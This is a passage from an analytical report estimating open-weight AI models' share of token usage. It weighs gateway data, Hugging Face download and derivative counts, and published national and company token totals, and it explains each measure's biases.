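A few heavy users can shift the totals. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending, showing that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. Vercel's June figures suggest that open-weight use was also concentrated. If its enterprise customers resemble the rest, an eighth of customers produced all the open-weight traffic, which was 29% of tokens. Those customers must have averaged at least 2.3 times as many tokens as customers overall, and more if they also used closed models.

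Agents concentrate the traffic further. In April, 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with the model calling a tool, such as a database search. These requests used 58.9% of tokens, or about five times as many per request as the others. (Vercel's figure of 2.6 compares them with the average request.) Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, so a customer who upgraded and sent the same number of requests would add many more tokens to the open-weight total. But long agent runs also raise closed models' totals, and by the end of July K3's requests were about as long as Claude Opus 4.8's, so the net effect on open-weight models' share is unclear.

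Free models also distort the count. Space Bunny Alpha, an anonymous preview, climbed to third place on OpenRouter in less than a week. Developers have often offered such previews for free, and customers may use a free model for work they would never pay for. Space Bunny Alpha's tokens still count in full, and they count as closed-model tokens until the developer releases the weights.

Vercel calculates spending shares from list prices because many teams use their own accounts with model developers, and Vercel does not see what they pay. Large customers often negotiate discounts. If customers paid 20% below list price for closed models and full price for open-weight ones, the open-weight share of August spending would be 17% instead of 14%. Databricks also uses list prices, but it prices text stored from earlier requests at the developers' lower rate for such text.

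Ramp's data, which come from outside the gateways, fit Menlo's open-weight share of 19% better than Vercel's 56%. The price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September. At Menlo's September prices of $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, Menlo's share gives an average of $0.59 and Vercel's gives $0.38. However, Ramp's customers may buy a different mix of models.

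## What downloads show and what no platform sees

Gateways miss usage by companies that self-host models. These companies often get the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to download. Its download counts can't measure open-weight models' share of all AI use, because closed models have no downloads. The counts can only rank open-weight models against each other, and they are a poor guide even to how much people use each model.

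### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights are split across many of them. To avoid counting one download many times, the site counts requests for a "query file", according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. By default this is config.json, a short file that describes the model. Every request for it counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which returns information about the file but not its contents. A program can therefore add to the count without downloading any weights.

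The public download figures also include repeat requests from the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a paid extra for organisations, offers more detailed logs that include unique downloaders.

If the invented firm from earlier ran its open-weight model on its own servers, all 60 billion of its monthly tokens could come from a single download. By contrast, an automated software test that requests config.json 1,000 times a day would add 30,000 downloads a month without processing any text. Such tests are common. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, test it automatically with OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone still uses, and each test can download the model again.

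The most downloaded model in a July 2026 snapshot was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for search and can't write text. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for the top 3,000 models. That puts the total at about 2.8 billion. These counts apparently cover a single month, since The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report, gives the same model 1.55 billion downloads over seven months, or about 221 million a month.

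### What the download studies found

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in just over five years. That is fewer than the raw count for 3,000 models in what seems to be one month of 2026. Growth explains some of the difference, but repeat requests probably explain much of it.

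Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models grew sixfold in a year, to 2.04 billion by March 2026. They excluded models that only classify text or convert it into numbers. They used raw counts but removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025.

Other published totals are much larger. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, compares Hugging Face's figures with Alibaba's own in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports a still higher number from a Chinese ministry official for all Chinese models.

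| Source | What the count covers | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models of all kinds, repeats removed | June 2020–August 2025 | 2.2 billion |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023–March 2026 | 2.04 billion |
| Hugging Face, cited by CCPIT | Qwen on Hugging Face | 2026, to about August | 2.045 billion |
| Alibaba, cited by CCPIT | Qwen on all platforms | Cumulative, to August 2026 | Over 3 billion |
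| Ministry official, cited by Xinhua | All Chinese open-weight models | Cumulative, to July 2026 | Over 10 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen took six months to reach the 3 billion downloads cited by Alibaba, so the period is also in dispute. The official's figure of 10 billion is nearly nine times the 1.15 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for Chinese models up to March. A wider range of models, downloads from other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and rapid growth could each account for part of the gap.

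Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads vary for similar reasons. For models released in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%. But 57.6% of those downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international groups, many of whom adapt other developers' models. Excluding those models, China's share is 40%. Hugging Face (2026) reported 41% for roughly the following half-year and the months before it, and Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals imply 56%. All three sources put China ahead of the United States, so the lead looks real, but its size depends on the method.

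How downloads are counted can reverse a ranking. Longpre and colleagues attributed 9.6% of that year's downloads to DeepSeek and 4.6% to Qwen. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had only 128 million four months later. Removing repeat downloads lowers the count for small models, which automated tests fetch most often, and Qwen has many small models. Longpre and colleagues also credited repackaged copies to whoever repackaged them. One such account, run by the community around LM Studio (a program for running models on a personal computer), had 16.4% of downloads, more than any model developer.

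### Downloads compared with tokens

Most downloads are of small models. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Models with under 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads of the language models that Lambert and Brand tracked. The models that handle most open-weight traffic on gateways, such as Kimi and DeepSeek, are far larger.

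Lambert and Brand argue that Hugging Face downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use. This holds for countries, as Chinese models overtook American ones in both downloads and OpenRouter tokens in 2025, but not for individual developers. By August 2025, none of Meta's models was among OpenRouter's ten most used open-weight models, yet Meta's models had the second-most downloads in March 2026, with 476 million. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, handled 27.2% of the top ten's tokens a month later without a matching rise in downloads.

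Longpre and colleagues consider filtered downloads more reliable than OpenRouter's data, because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and attracts traffic for models that are hard to buy elsewhere. They count only downloads made in the year after a model's release, before automated requests overwhelm the data. This makes downloads a better measure of what developers are trying out, but not of how much text the models process, because a company that downloads a model once is counted once however much it uses the model.

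### Models built on other models

A derivative is a model made from another model, for example by training it further or compressing it. By August 2026, Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Developers added about 180–210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. That rate is consistent with 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which reports that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own count, reported by Fortune in August, was over 300,000.

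Unlike a download, each derivative shows that someone chose a model and did at least some work on it, though the work may be slight. The AI Wire counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. If Hugging Face counts them all as derivatives, they make up nearly a fifth of its Qwen total. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and still find that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's models.

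The number of derivatives is a poor measure of how much models are used. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of all models have had fewer than 200 downloads. Some of the most heavily used derivatives never appear there because companies keep them private, as Cursor does with the Composer models it built on Kimi.

### Traffic outside the gateways

Two main kinds of open-weight use bypass gateways. One is self-hosting, which Aubakirova and colleagues say is most common for small models. A model with a few billion parameters can run on a single graphics card or a good laptop, so users have little reason to pay a provider. The other is direct sales by inference providers and developers such as Moonshot. Nearly all traffic at Fireworks, an inference provider, goes to models specialised on customers' data, and a customer's private model would not normally be listed on a public gateway.

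They also miss most closed-model use, including everything people type into the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. Google's Gemini app alone has more than a billion monthly users, according to an October report (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Published token totals give an idea of the missing volume. Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, 40% more than three months earlier, according to Rijo. That is about 320 trillion a week. One closed model, Gemini 4 Neon, had processed 100 trillion API tokens less than three weeks after its launch on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). The 2025 OpenRouter study covered about 100 trillion tokens over roughly two years.

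China's national total passed 500 trillion AI tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That is about ten times Google's total.

| Total | Date in 2026 | Tokens per week | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | September | About 90 trillion | Leading models on one gateway |
| Google | October | About 320 trillion | Requests through Google's API, worldwide |
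| China | June | About 3,500 trillion | All model processing, open and closed |
| Menlo's estimate | September | About 3,600 trillion | Use by US enterprises, open and closed |

These totals count different things. Google's API figure excludes use of its own app, while China's figure presumably includes chatbots and other consumer products. Menlo calculated its total from its estimate that 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month were 19% of the market.

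The Chinese figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) puts the daily total at just over 140 trillion tokens in March, so it more than tripled in three months. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) forecasts 100,000 trillion tokens for the whole year. But at 500 trillion a day, the second half alone would come to 92,000 trillion, leaving 8,000 trillion for the first half. At the March rate, China would have used that many in 57 days. Either the forecast was too low or the sources count tokens differently.

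Google's token total casts some doubt on Menlo's. If half of Google's API tokens came from US enterprises, those tokens would make up about 4.5% of Menlo's total. Menlo estimates that Google receives 9% of enterprise API spending, so a Google token would have to cost about twice the average. That is possible, but much of Google's traffic on Vercel went to Gemini Flash, a cheap model, so Menlo's total is more likely too high.

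### Bounding the open-weight share

Adding one closed developer's direct traffic to OpenRouter's shows how far a gateway can be from the market. Open-weight models handled between 36 and 62 trillion of OpenRouter's 90 trillion tokens in that September week, or 40–69%. If nearly all of Google's API tokens went to its closed models, the open-weight share of the two totals combined was only about 9–15%. (Some requests to Gemini appear in both totals, but removing them changes the result by less than a point.)

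This combined share is not an estimate for the whole market, because it adds a large closed seller but no comparable seller of open-weight models. The open-weight share would reach half if inference providers and self-hosting added another 290–340 trillion open-weight tokens a week. Menlo estimates about 680 trillion tokens a week for US enterprises alone, so open-weight use outside OpenRouter could easily supply the additional 290–340 trillion.

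Strict bounds on the open-weight share of the whole market are too wide to be useful. Suppose the world uses 7,000 trillion tokens a week, roughly the Chinese total plus Menlo's. At least 36 trillion open-weight tokens appear in OpenRouter's logs, and Google's API handles about 320 trillion closed ones. The open-weight share is then between 0.5% and 95%, and a larger market would widen the range.

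Narrowing the estimate requires assumptions, especially about China, because no one has published how its total splits between open and closed models. Chinese developers release many open-weight models but also run closed ones. Assuming Menlo is right about US enterprises, open-weight models' share of the two markets combined would be about 20% if they handle 20% of China's tokens, and 49% if they handle 80%.

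Both results leave out the rest of the world and American developers' consumer apps, which run mostly on closed models. If those apps added 3,500 trillion closed-model tokens a week, which is only a guess, the range would fall to 13–33%.

Better gateway data would barely improve estimates of the combined open-weight share. In the two-market calculation, a 10-point change in China's open-weight share changes the combined share by 5 points, whereas doubling all the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter would change it by less than 1 point.
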